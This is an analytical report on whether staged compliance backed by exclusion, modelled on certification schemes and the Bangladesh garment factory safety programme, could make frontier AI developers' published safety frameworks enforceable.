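# Staged compliance backed by exclusion: can it make private safety standards credible for AI developers?

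## Private standards, staged compliance and AI safety frameworks: the basics

A garment factory in Bangladesh that keeps missing deadlines for safety repairs can lose the business of every clothing brand in the country's factory safety programme. This is the last step of a procedure that the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council (2022) adopted for the factories it inspects. An AI developer that breaks its own published safety policy may face legal trouble in some places, but it does not lose a membership or certificate.

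### What a private standard is

A private standard is a set of requirements that companies, industry bodies or civil-society groups, rather than governments, write and enforce. A scheme is the standard plus the organisation that runs it, the auditors who check firms against it, and the sanctions for failing.

Much of the research on such schemes deals with "voluntary sustainability standards", which cover matters like logging, fishing and farm labour. *Voluntary Sustainability Standards in International Trade* (Marx and Depoorter, 2023) traces them to 1928, when the Demeter mark for biodynamic farms appeared. Their number grew slowly until the 1990s, then rapidly until the early 2010s. By 2022 one database listed about 300 and another more than 450. They spread partly because governments failed to agree. For example, the 1992 Earth Summit produced no binding commitment on deforestation, and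 private forest certification developed instead.

Who writes a standard varies. Most technology standards come from standing organisations whose participants negotiate until they reach consensus (Mueller and Yoo 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*). Some of these organisations consist mostly of companies, while others also admit academics and civil-society groups. Sustainability schemes typically break broad principles, often taken from international treaties, into indicators that an auditor can check. For instance, a commitment to gender equality becomes a minimum of six weeks' maternity leave. The firms that have to comply may have little say in this. Marx and Depoorter cite a study of 33 scheme organisations, only a quarter of which gave producers votes or seats.

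The scheme organisation usually leaves the checking to others. It appoints an accreditation body to confirm that certification bodies are competent, and the certification bodies send auditors to the firm. The firm picks its certification body from the approved list and pays it, so an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a client who could hire someone else next year. In the Bangladesh programme, the council's own engineers inspect the factories.

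Some private standards involve no certificate. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) points out that companies such as Nike, Apple and Walmart write requirements on workplace safety or child labour into their supply contracts, and a supplier that breaks them risks a fine or losing the contract.

### Why firms join

The most obvious reason to seek certification is to win or keep customers. Marx and Depoorter describe an Indonesian coffee plantation that applied in 2004 for a certificate from UTZ, a sustainable farming scheme, because it wanted to export more to Europe. Three years later it sought a second certificate, from the Rainforest Alliance, because its main export buyer, a Japanese company, had started to require one. In 2019 the plantation decided not to renew the UTZ certificate, which had not helped it enter European markets, but it kept the Rainforest Alliance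 one. Certified goods can also fetch higher prices, though nobody guarantees the premium, and powerful firms further along the supply chain often capture it.

Companies also join outside schemes to protect their reputations. Around 1990, campaigners began targeting brand-name retailers directly, a tactic that one Greenpeace activist likened to "discovering gunpowder". Retailers that had answered the first protests with their own codes of conduct then faced accusations of breaking them, and joining an outside scheme offered some protection.

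Firms also join private standards schemes to avoid regulation. Mueller and Yoo base much of their case for governing AI through private standards on this motive. They argue that firms know regulators may impose something more coercive if voluntary efforts look inadequate, and they cite empirical research on corporate environmental policy as support. Clark and Hadfield add that an industry that expects regulation has an incentive to organise itself early so that it can shape the rules. However, the strength of this motive depends on how strongly firms expect a law, and Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, would cost a company money without any immediate return.

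What a firm can lose through exclusion depends largely on why it joined. The coffee plantation would have lost its main export buyer along with its Rainforest Alliance certificate. A company that joined only to prevent a law from passing would lose very little once lawmakers lost interest.

### From a failed inspection to exclusion

In 2019 an auditor found that the same plantation paid its workers when they finished a job, as is customary in Indonesian coffee growing, but the Rainforest Alliance required daily pay. The auditor and the company agreed on a time frame to fix this. The company changed its payments, paid for an extra audit at half the price of the annual one, and kept its certificate.

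Most breaches that schemes deal with are probably more like this than like a scandal, and the vocabulary of staged compliance starts from such cases. A corrective action plan is a dated list of the faults a firm must fix after an inspection. The grace period is the time between the finding of a breach and exclusion. During this period, a scheme may impose interim sanctions, which penalize the firm while it is still in the scheme. For example, the scheme may publish the firm's name, or buyers may place no new orders. Suspension is also an interim sanction, in which the firm cannot use its certificate or listing until it fixes the fault.

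Exclusion is the loss of membership, certificate, listing or customers for failing the standard. It is usually called delisting when a scheme strikes the firm from a list. Marx and Depoorter describe withdrawal of a certificate as the response to severe and repeated non-compliance. How much this harms a firm depends on what it loses along with the certificate. In the Bangladesh programme, the loss is large. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council*, written by campaigners who favour the mechanism, a factory that refused to make repairs could no longer sell to any of more than 200 buyers.

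Those buyers are gatekeepers, meaning parties that control something the firm needs and can withhold it. Orders are the usual example, but market access, insurance or computing power would also work. Without a gatekeeper's backing, a scheme organisation can do little more than remove a firm from its website.

A firm's outside option, meaning what it can still earn through other buyers, markets or schemes after exclusion, limits the gatekeeper's power. The plantation that did not renew its UTZ certificate is the extreme case, because it had so little to lose by leaving that it left unprompted. Rival schemes also improve the outside option. Environmental groups promoted the Forest Stewardship Council, and the industry-driven Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification arose in reaction, with rules that suited forestry companies better. Those companies have since had a choice of scheme.

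### Two kinds of staged pathway

A staged pathway is a series of steps with deadlines for bringing a non-compliant firm up to the standard. If the firm fails, the scheme excludes it. Schemes use these pathways at two points in a firm's membership.

An entry pathway admits a firm before it meets the standard. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies wild fisheries, runs one for fisheries that could not yet pass its assessment. They work through an independently verified action plan and are meant to enter full assessment within five years, according to the MSC's *MSC launches its Improvement Program* (2024). The rules for the pilot version, set out in the MSC's *In-Transition to MSC (ITM) Program Requirements and Guidance* (2023) and replaced in October 2024, required a fishery to leave after two consecutive checks found its progress inadequate.

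Escalation is a series of increasingly severe sanctions on a firm that already participates and is in breach. Under the Bangladesh procedure, for example, a factory that misses its repair deadlines moves through three stages, and at the third the participating brands stop doing business with it.

A factory under escalation could lose its existing orders if it is excluded, while a fishery on an entry pathway would mostly lose the chance of future benefits. The fishery cannot put the Marine Stewardship Council's label on its fish, although the council's *The MSC Improvement Program and supply chain partners* describes possible access to certified supply chains once a fishery meets certain performance requirements. A scheme that gives firms more on entry has more to take away later, but it also leaves them with less reason to complete the process.

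### Why not exclude at once?

The simplest rule would be to shut out any firm that fails. In the Bangladesh programme, shutting out every factory with an open fault would probably exclude a large share of the factories, including some well on the way to being safe. The programme's current sponsor is the International Accord, a successor to the Bangladesh Accord, the 2013 agreement between clothing brands and unions on factory safety. The International Accord's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives 156,325 safety findings at 1,773 factories up to 30 June 2026, or about 88 per factory. The council had verified 81% of them as corrected. That leaves roughly 30,000 without verified correction, an average of 17 per factory, though some factories will have none and others many more.

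Firms that could improve often lack money or skills rather than will. Marx, Depoorter and colleagues (2024), in *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards*, warn that producers in low- and middle-income countries already drop out of supply chains where certification has become mandatory in practice, because they cannot afford certification, compliance and monitoring. A grace period lets a scheme find out whether a firm is unable or unwilling to improve. In Bangladesh, the council suspends escalation while a factory's request for financial help from its buyers is unresolved.

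Exclusion also affects people who did nothing wrong. When a factory loses its orders, its workers may lose their jobs and its buyers have to find another supplier. Direct evidence of the harm to workers is thin. The closest is a warning from UNFSS (2025), the United Nations forum on sustainability standards, that exclusion from global markets threatens the livelihoods of millions, but that warning concerns new legal requirements, not private schemes. The Bangladesh programme at least recognises the problem. The International Accord's *Accord Signatory Monitoring Report* (2024) calls the final step "responsible disengagement" and provides for a notice period.

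Excluding a factory also ends the private scheme's influence over it. The council's staff stop dealing with the factory and hand it over to the government's inspectorate, so anyone still working there depends on an inspector whom the scheme does not control. A scheme therefore has good reason to threaten exclusion much more often than it carries it out.

Staged compliance also fails if companies have unlimited time to comply. Many seafood companies already buy from "fishery improvement projects", which are efforts to make a fishery sustainable over time, and the Marine Stewardship Council says that the effectiveness of these projects varies significantly. If a buyer treats a fishery that promises to improve like one that has improved, the fishery that spent money on real changes gains no advantage with that buyer. Deadlines backed by exclusion are meant to prevent this.

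Under staged compliance, the hazard persists during the grace period. This is tolerable for late wages but much less so for a cracked column. The Bangladesh procedure therefore treats failure to fix an immediate risk at once as grounds for escalation. How long a scheme can safely wait depends on how bad the worst outcome is and how soon it could happen.

### What an AI safety framework is

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply in response. The most relevant developers here are frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and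 four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Most of these policies set capability thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, in the version METR examined, was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to protect it better against theft and misuse. Eight of the twelve policies also name conditions for halting development.

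A safety framework is a standard, but it lacks much of the rest of the scheme found in the garment programme. The company that has to meet the requirements also writes them, and it can rewrite them, since all twelve policies provide for later updates. All twelve also address accountability, but METR describes this element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. Clark and Hadfield had already raised this objection to self-regulation in 2020. They argued that companies may well regulate themselves in response to political pressure, but that nobody outside has a formal right to hold them to it.

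California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now fills part of the gap by requiring a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The developer owes this duty to the state, whereas a private scheme works by making a developer that falls short liable to lose customers or standing.

AI also has private standards in the more usual sense. A joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, has issued dozens of them since 2017. Mueller and Yoo note that most of its work so far concerns terminology and management practices, and adoption is voluntary.

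Staged compliance backed by exclusion could help enforce safety frameworks only if a developer believes that it would lose more from exclusion than from complying, and that someone with the power to exclude it would do so. The second condition may be harder to meet for AI. A clothing brand that drops one of 1,773 factories has many others to order from, but METR lists only twelve AI developers, so a business that cut one off would have far fewer alternatives.

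## When a threat of exclusion is believed

A firm that misses a deadline can fix the fault or wait to see whether the scheme excludes it. The better choice for the firm depends on how much it would lose from exclusion, how soon, and how likely it thinks exclusion is.

### The firm's choice

Suppose that membership earns a firm r more per period than its outside option, and that complying costs it c per period. The firm values money received next period at a fraction d (the discount factor) of money received today, so an income of r in every period is worth r/(1 − d) in total. A firm that stalls keeps its membership for the grace period of N periods, after which the scheme excludes it with probability q. Here q is the chance that the scheme detects the breach, multiplied by the chance that it is then willing to act.

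A firm that complies at once gets (r − c)/(1 − d). A firm that stalls saves the cost of compliance, but with probability q it loses r in every period after the first N. That loss is worth d^N × r/(1 − d) today, so stalling is worth (r − q × d^N × r)/(1 − d). Stalling to the end is therefore no better than complying when

c ≤ q × d^N × r

The table works this out for r = 100 and d = 0.9. The numbers are only illustrative.

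| Chance of exclusion (q) | Grace period (N) | Highest c at which stalling does not pay | The same, if the scheme starts a new procedure each time the firm escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 2 periods | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 periods | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| 0.3 | 2 periods | 24.3 | 56.1 |

In this example, three extra periods of grace weaken the threat by about a quarter, while a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.3 weakens it by more than half. The inequality assumes that a firm that escapes exclusion once never faces it again. The last column drops that assumption. If the scheme opens a new case with a new grace period each time a firm escapes, the limit rises to q × d^N × r / (1 − (1 − q) × d^N). Opening new cases helps most when q is low.

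The strength of the threat also depends on the discount factor, d. A firm that is short of cash may care much less about next year's orders than about this month's wages. With d = 0.7 instead of 0.9, the first figure in the table falls from 64.8 to 39.2. The threat is then weakest against the firms that struggle most to pay for repairs.

The threat's effect depends on the q that the firm believes, which can differ from the true one. In *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how governments can combine persuasion and punishment, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) discuss Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors. Because the fines were tiny, the inspectors emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court and presented prosecution as the inevitable result of non-compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country like the United States.

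Some firms comply even when the inequality fails. In the same book, Ayres and Braithwaite report that for-profit nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements where inspectors never took legal action. Managers said they agreed because it was the law or because it was good for the residents. So the inequality is a condition for compliance only among firms that would stall if stalling were profitable.

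### Lost business as a sanction

The model depends on r being large, and Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain why it may not be. They consider a market in which buyers can judge quality only after purchase. They assume that no court enforces the seller's promise, that managers place no value on honesty, and that buyers tell each other everything, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses them all.

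Even then, the threat of lost business can fail. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers the cost of making a good product. An honest seller earns no extra profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it cheats. For the seller to stay honest, the price must be high enough that its future profits exceed the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay. If the seller's output is fixed, their condition is the inequality above with q = 1 and N = 1, since buyers always discover cheating one period late. With r = 100 and d = 0.9, stalling is unprofitable at any compliance cost up to 90.

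Investments that a firm cannot recover also give it something to lose. Klein and Leffler give the example of a luxurious carpet cut to fit a particular shop. The carpet works like collateral because it loses its value if customers stop coming. A factory that has bought machinery to suit one group of brands is probably in a similar position.

A known end date can make the threat of exclusion ineffective. In the last period a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for high quality in that period, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that this requires buyers to know a date beyond which the firm will not produce, and that the threat may still work if the end is uncertain. A private scheme that everyone expects a law to replace on a fixed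 date could fail in the same way.

In a survey of research on how people enforce incomplete contracts, MacLeod objects that the efficiency of this sanction depends heavily on what is being sold. He finds that it is generally not the best arrangement available, and that performance pay or better law would often work better. Klein and Leffler concede that a contract with legal penalties may cost less where a third party can measure quality cheaply.

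The model is also harder to apply to safety, because it assumes that buyers eventually discover bad quality by using the product. People can't learn from wearing a shirt whether the factory had a usable fire exit. A safety scheme has to supply that information through inspections, and q is lower if a firm can hide its breaches.

### Why firms wait until the last step

The firm's third option is to wait through the grace period and comply just before the scheme would exclude it. If nothing happens to the firm in the meantime, waiting is always better than complying at once, because the firm keeps the full value of membership and saves c in each of the N periods.

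With r = 100, d = 0.9 and c = 40, complying at once is worth 600, waiting two periods and then complying is worth 676, and waiting five periods is worth about 764. At the last step exclusion is immediate, so the firm no longer discounts it and complies if c is at most q × r. With q = 0.8 that limit is 80, so this firm would comply at the last moment under either grace period, and the longer one would only prolong the hazard. With q = 0.3 the limit is 30, and the firm would not comply at all.

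A firm cannot delay every repair this way. A factory, for example, cannot install a sprinkler system the night before the deadline. If the repair takes most of the grace period, the firm has to decide near the beginning, and the first inequality is the right guide. Schemes can also make firms decide early by setting intermediate deadlines, such as one for the design and one for the installation, as long as missing them has consequences.

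Otherwise the scheme needs an interim sanction that costs the firm at least c per period, because with anything smaller the firm gains by waiting. When most of the cost of compliance is a single repair, the sanction per period can be much smaller than the repair cost. At d = 0.9, a one-off repair costing 400 is equivalent to a cost of 40 per period forever, so a sanction of 40 per period removes the gain from delay.

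Ayres and Braithwaite discuss the same problem in government regulation, drawing on a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms negotiate with the regulator over compliance. A rational firm holds out even if complying would be cheaper than the eventual penalty, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Holding out is no longer rational if delay brings heavier penalties and more frequent inspections. Delays can be long. According to Atkinson, in *Profiting from Pollution*, the copper company ASARCO avoided complying with American air pollution law for ten years before it settled.

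A scheme's operators rarely know each firm's compliance cost, c, so they cannot set the interim sanction at exactly that level, but they can raise it over time. Suppose the sanction is 10 in the first period, 30 in the second and 50 in the third. A firm with c = 20 will wait one period and then comply, and a firm with c = 40 will wait two. Only the firms that hold out longest then face the heaviest sanctions, though the operators have to tolerate some delay from the others.

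### Sanctions that grow with each step

Ayres and Braithwaite's best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator uses sanctions less often the more severe they are. In their example, the regulator first tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily suspends the firm's licence or shuts the plant, and finally revokes the licence permanently. The regulator is forgiving if the firm starts to cooperate.

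One reason for having so many steps is that firms may not believe a threat to impose a single drastic sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite mention regulators whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is politically impossible except for the most extraordinary offences, so the station can ignore the threat in ordinary cases. In the model, r is enormous but q is close to zero. Smaller sanctions have a higher q because the regulator can use them.

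Their other reason is that starting with punishment insults firms that already mean to comply and can turn them against the regulator. It also costs more than persuasion. They point out that a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group that had very large powers, such as closing down a broadcaster or a life insurer, but almost never used them. This is what the pyramid predicts if firms gave in early, but it would also happen if the agencies were too timid to act. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how effective the agencies were.

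The theory also assumes that firms expect to deal with the regulator again. Ayres and Braithwaite take their game theory from John Scholz. In his *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, firms cooperate only if they care enough about future encounters to give up short-term gains from evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once.

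Critics often say that the pyramid guides what a regulator should do after finding a problem, which may be easier than finding it. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what such theories offer a regulator that struggles to detect problems and to move its inspectors where they are needed. Escalating step by step also takes time, during which the hazard remains.

The economist Winston Harrington (1988) proposed a different way to get more compliance from modest sanctions. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model. The regulator divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves firms between them according to their compliance records. A firm that inspectors find in breach pays its fine and then faces closer scrutiny.

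Suppose the fine is 10 and being in the stricter group costs a firm 15 per period in extra inspections and fines for the next five periods. At d = 0.9, those five periods cost the firm about 55 today, which raises the total cost of a detected breach from 10 to about 65. A private scheme could set up a similar stricter group on its own authority, without asking any buyer to drop a supplier.

Harrington wanted to explain why American firms often complied with environmental rules even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violators and the expected penalties were small. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency overlooks some breaches to get better compliance elsewhere. Harrington's model assumes that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. The main criticism of the model comes from Raymond (1999), who shows in *Enforcement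 leverage when penalties are restricted* that the results do not necessarily hold without those assumptions. People may also respond less strongly than the model predicts, as Cason and Gangadharan found in a laboratory experiment.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom also identified graduated sanctions, by comparing communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. The first penalty for breaking a rule was often surprisingly small, with heavier ones for serious or repeated offences. She argued that a small penalty is enough to remind the offender and to reassure everyone else that rule-breakers are noticed. A heavy penalty for one lapse in a bad year could cause lasting resentment.

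However, Ostrom's successful communities were mostly small, and their members could watch each other work and expected to remain neighbours. It is unclear how far her findings apply to companies in different countries whose breaches only an auditor can see. Comparing cases also cannot establish that graduated sanctions made these communities last.

### The scheme's choice

The analysis so far treats q as fixed, but the scheme's willingness to exclude a firm depends on what the scheme would lose. A scheme that excludes a firm can lose a fee, its influence over that firm, and perhaps the goodwill of buyers who need the firm's products. Backing down also carries a risk, because other members may conclude that they can stall too.

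Let K be the cost to the scheme of excluding the firm. There are m other members, the compliance of each is worth v to the scheme, and a share p of them would stop complying if the scheme backed down. The scheme then gains from carrying out its threat only if

K < m × p × v

Chester Bowles, who worked in the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, gave a rough idea of what p might be. Ayres and Braithwaite cite his conclusion that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% were likely to comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These percentages are one official's impression of wartime price controls and should not be taken literally. If they held in a scheme of 1,600 members, the compliance of 1,200 firms would depend on how the scheme treated about 80.

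A threat of exclusion is much more credible in a large scheme than in a small one. Suppose that excluding a firm harms the scheme as much as losing the compliance of ten members (K = 10v). In a scheme of about 1,600 members, roughly the size of the Bangladesh programme, exclusion is worthwhile if backing down would lead more than 0.6% of the others to stop complying. In a scheme of five, which is closer to what a scheme for frontier developers would look like, the scheme would lose less by backing down than by excluding the firm, even if all four other members then stopped complying. K is also likely to be higher in a small scheme, since each member accounts for a large part of the scheme's income and of the industry it covers.

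On the other hand, p may be much higher in a small group. Each of five members will know what happened to the other four, whereas most of 1,600 factories may never hear about a given case. A large scheme therefore has to make its cases known, and Ayres and Braithwaite recommend publicising the escalation against one firm so that the whole industry hears of it. Shimshack and Ward (2005) also suggest that a fine on one plant may show others that the regulator is willing to punish them. But p cannot exceed 1, so even when every member is watching, visibility makes the threat credible in a five-member scheme only if the scheme loses less by excluding a firm than it gains from the other four complying.

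A threat of exclusion also costs more to maintain when the scheme has to carry it out often. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that maintaining the same expected penalty costs a regulator more for frequent violators than for firms that rarely offend, because it must keep imposing penalties that are costly to impose. A scheme can therefore sustain its threat at low cost if most of its members comply, but it may face more exclusions than it can afford if it has admitted many firms with poor records.

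One way to lower K is to offer leniency to a firm that helps with its own punishment, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggest. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct. Another way is to give firms plenty of warning and enough time to comply, which Ayres and Braithwaite think improves a regulator's reputation for fairness. That reputation should make an eventual exclusion easier to defend.

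Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with great powers it rarely uses is vulnerable the first time it tries to use them, because a defeat in court or a political retreat would show every firm that the threat was weak. A regulator can also damage its own credibility. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called his agency "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in certain legislation. The tribunal still had strong powers elsewhere, but Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters would keep believing in them.

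## The Bangladesh garment safety programme, stage by stage

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. Shortly afterwards, 40 clothing brands and retailers signed the Bangladesh Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the number of companies had risen to 220, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The programme is a good test of the theory in the previous section because it has a severe final sanction and public records of which factories received it.

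### What binds the brands

The Bangladesh Accord was a contract, unlike the codes of conduct that brands had written for themselves. If a brand broke it, the unions could take the brand to binding arbitration. In 2016, the unions IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands before the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

Brands must also stop buying from factories that refuse to cooperate. Article 30 of the current agreement, the International Accord, obliges a brand to require its suppliers to take part fully in inspections, repairs, training and the complaints process. The brand must warn any supplier that fails to do so and "ultimately terminate the business relationship" (quoted in Clean Clothes Campaign, *Backsliding Toward Disaster?*, 2025).

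This duty makes it harder for a brand to keep using an unsafe factory. A brand acting alone might well stay with a cheap and reliable factory even if its fire exits were unsafe, especially if a competitor would take over the capacity it gave up. Under the agreement, all the participating brands have to leave the factory together, and a brand that stays risks a claim from the unions.

However, a brand can decline to sign again, as Hugo Boss did in January 2026 with the sister programme in Pakistan. After months of criticism from labour organisations, it announced that it would rejoin in January 2027, as reported in TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In April, the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026) announced that brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal. A known end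 date can weaken a threat of exclusion, but signatories renewed their commitments in 2018, 2021 and 2023, so few factory owners are likely to count on the threat disappearing.

### The handover to the council

In 2018 the programme nearly lost its base in Bangladesh. Factory owners who had lost the brands' business went to court, and the government threatened to shut the programme down. In May 2019 the programme's steering committee reached a deal with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the main owners' association. Just Style reported that the deal let the programme continue for a 281-day transition period. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the local office, staff and policies on 1 June 2020.

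The handover divided the power to exclude factories. The council inspects factories and decides when to exclude one, but it cannot legally force brands to stop buying, as The Daily Star pointed out. The brands' duty to stop buying still comes from their contract with the unions, and the International Accord's secretariat in Amsterdam monitors whether they comply.

### What happens to a factory that misses a deadline

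The council approved the current form of its escalation protocol in December 2022. As a hypothetical example, the council's engineers inspect a knitwear factory that supplies four participating brands and find 100 faults, including the lack of a fire alarm system. The factory and its brands draw up a corrective action plan. When the engineers return, the owner has fixed 92 of the faults but has not started on the alarm, and its deadline has passed.

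The RMG Sustainability Council lists about a dozen grounds for escalation, including letting a deadline expire with no observable progress, refusing entry to inspectors, failing to cooperate with the investigation of a safety complaint, and failing the final tests of a fire system three times. Several grounds concern paperwork, such as late engineering assessments or alarm design documents. These serve as the intermediate deadlines that the previous section recommended for long repairs. The council's chief safety officer can also escalate for reasons not on the list.

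**Stage 1** begins with a letter to the factory, copied to its brands, any union at the factory and the International Accord. The owner has five days to report back, and the engineers set a deadline for each overdue repair. If inspectors find new problems in the meantime, the factory gets another letter but stays at Stage 1. It moves to Stage 2 only if it misses the deadlines in a letter it has already received.

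If our owner misses them, he moves to **Stage 2** and has to attend a meeting with the council, his brands and any factory union. They go through the outstanding repairs, how he will pay for them, and what happens if he fails. He then commits to a dated action plan, and council staff update their record of his progress every week.

At this point the owner says he cannot afford the alarm and asks the brands for money. His request suspends the escalation. The International Accord's secretariat reports whether he has supplied his financial documents and completed all the cheap and immediate repairs. Its steering committee can then dismiss the request or require the brands to address it. The protocol has no deadline for this decision, so an owner might apply mainly to gain time.

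If the committee dismisses the request and the owner misses the deadlines in his action plan, he may still get an extension. The protocol lists two conditions, without stating whether a factory must meet both. One is that the factory has corrected at least 90% of its initial faults, and the other is that the chief safety officer finds it cooperative and making consistent good progress. With 92 faults corrected, our factory meets the first condition even though it has no fire alarm. The Clean Clothes Campaign objects that almost all factories in the programme are above 90% and that the remaining faults can include deadly hazards. Counting faults gives a missing alarm the same weight as a missing sign. However, the revised plan must take account of how dangerous the remaining faults are, and engineers inspect the factory within two weeks of its last deadline.

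If the alarm is still missing, the chief safety officer can move the factory to **Stage 3**. The council asks the four brands to send formal termination emails and publishes the decision on its website. The exclusion also covers any extension buildings in the same compound. The council also asks the BGMEA, or its knitwear counterpart, the BKMEA, to stop issuing the factory's "utilization declarations", customs permits that let an exporter import fabric and other materials duty-free. The association has four weeks to prove it has stopped.

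The owner could have left the procedure at any time before Stage 3 by installing the alarm and having the council verify it. A factory at Stage 2 can leave with other repairs overdue if it has made significant progress on them. The protocol does not provide for readmission after Stage 3.

The protocol sets almost no time limits apart from the five days, the two weeks and the four weeks. If the engineers allowed three months at Stage 1, four at Stage 2 and three for the extension, the factory would have ten months from the first letter to exclusion, plus however long the finance request took. The protocol does not require the factory's brands to reduce their orders during this time. They receive copies of the letters and may choose to buy less, but otherwise the owner loses little by delaying.

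The threat is different for "independent" factories, which have no participating brand among their customers. According to Textile Focus, the BGMEA's president welcomed a change that let such factories join if his association nominated them. No brand can drop them at Stage 3, so they would mainly lose the customs permits, which their own trade association controls.

### How much the factories have repaired

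By 30 September 2026 the agreement covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord. The most detailed results, from three months earlier, show that the council had verified 81% of faults as corrected, excluding boilers, but the share varied widely by type of fault.

| Type of fault | Verified as corrected | Including repairs that factories report but the council has not yet verified |
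| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical, all | 92% | 95% |
| Structural, all | 74% | 78% |
| Fire, all | 69% | 83% |
| Fire: exit routes | 75% | 89% |
| Fire: alarms and detection | 55% | 66% |
| Fire: sprinklers and other suppression | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers | 13% | 73% |

*Figures from the International Accord for 30 June 2026.*

Factories face the same threat of exclusion whether they neglect their wiring or their sprinklers, so the threat cannot explain why they fix wiring so much more often. Differences in cost and technical difficulty probably explain it. In the model from the previous section, a threat large enough to make a factory replace a fuse box may be too small to make it install a sprinkler system.

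Some of the delay is due to the council. Factories had reported about 11,000 fire, electrical and structural repairs and roughly 14,000 boiler repairs that its engineers had not yet verified. Some of these reports may be wrong, but a factory cannot close a case until an engineer visits. By November 2025 the council was inspecting factories every four to five months, down from every eight.

These percentages are not comparable with older ones, because in January 2026 the International Accord changed how it calculates progress and began to report separately on the most important safety items. An early report on the Bangladesh Accord, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, also put progress at 81%, but that figure covered only faults from initial inspections and included unverified repairs reported by factories. The nearest equivalent for June 2026 is 87%.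 The June report lists 156,325 faults, while the International Accord's website gives 297,126 for September, with no explanation of the difference. The larger figure may include factories that have since left.

By November 2025, only 655 of the 1,881 factories that the RMG Sustainability Council covered, or 35%, had completed all the repairs from their first inspection, according to its *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026). The council attributes the slow completion mainly to fire alarms and suppression systems.

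### How many factories reach each stage

In the same report, 246 of the 1,881 factories were at Stage 1 of the council's protocol and 95 were at Stage 2. Another 514 had left escalation after the council verified their repairs, and 1,026 had never entered it. So 45% of the factories had entered escalation at some point, and 60% of those had since left it.

The figures are consistent with escalation working, but they overstate its success. A factory that reaches Stage 3 leaves the programme and drops out of the count. Some of the 514 would also have made the repairs without escalation, though later than planned.

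Exclusion is rare. The Clean Clothes Campaign counts 57 factories excluded between June 2020 and October 2024, or about 13 a year in a programme of well over a thousand factories. Exclusions fell from 24 in 2021 to 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. Moves to Stage 2 fell even faster, from 99 in 2022 to 32 in 2023 and 18 by October 2024.

The campaigners blame the fall in exclusions on weaker rules, especially the extension. They also cite minutes of a March 2023 council board meeting, which record that it was "much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now". But exclusions had begun to fall before the council approved the current protocol in December 2022. They could also have fallen because factories had repaired their worst faults, giving the council less reason to act. The data don't show which explanation is right. The decline may have ended, because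 the council sent three factories to Stage 3 in November 2025 alone, but one month is weak evidence.

For some dangerous equipment, the programme relies on shutdown rather than the threat of exclusion. By June 2026 its engineers had found critical faults in 641 boilers, about a fifth of those they had inspected. They had verified repairs to 51%, another 36% were out of use until repaired, and the remaining 13% had been shut down permanently. Shutting down a boiler protects workers during the grace period. It may also interrupt production, which gives the owner a reason to make repairs quickly.

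### What happens after exclusion

Before the 2019 deal, exclusion applied to every factory under the same owner. The steering committee gave this up in exchange for a commitment from the owners' associations to withhold customs permits from excluded factories. The BGMEA argued that a factory could not export without a permit, so an excluded factory could not switch to buyers outside the agreement. If the associations did not withdraw the permit within four weeks, the brands would have to drop all of the owner's factories.

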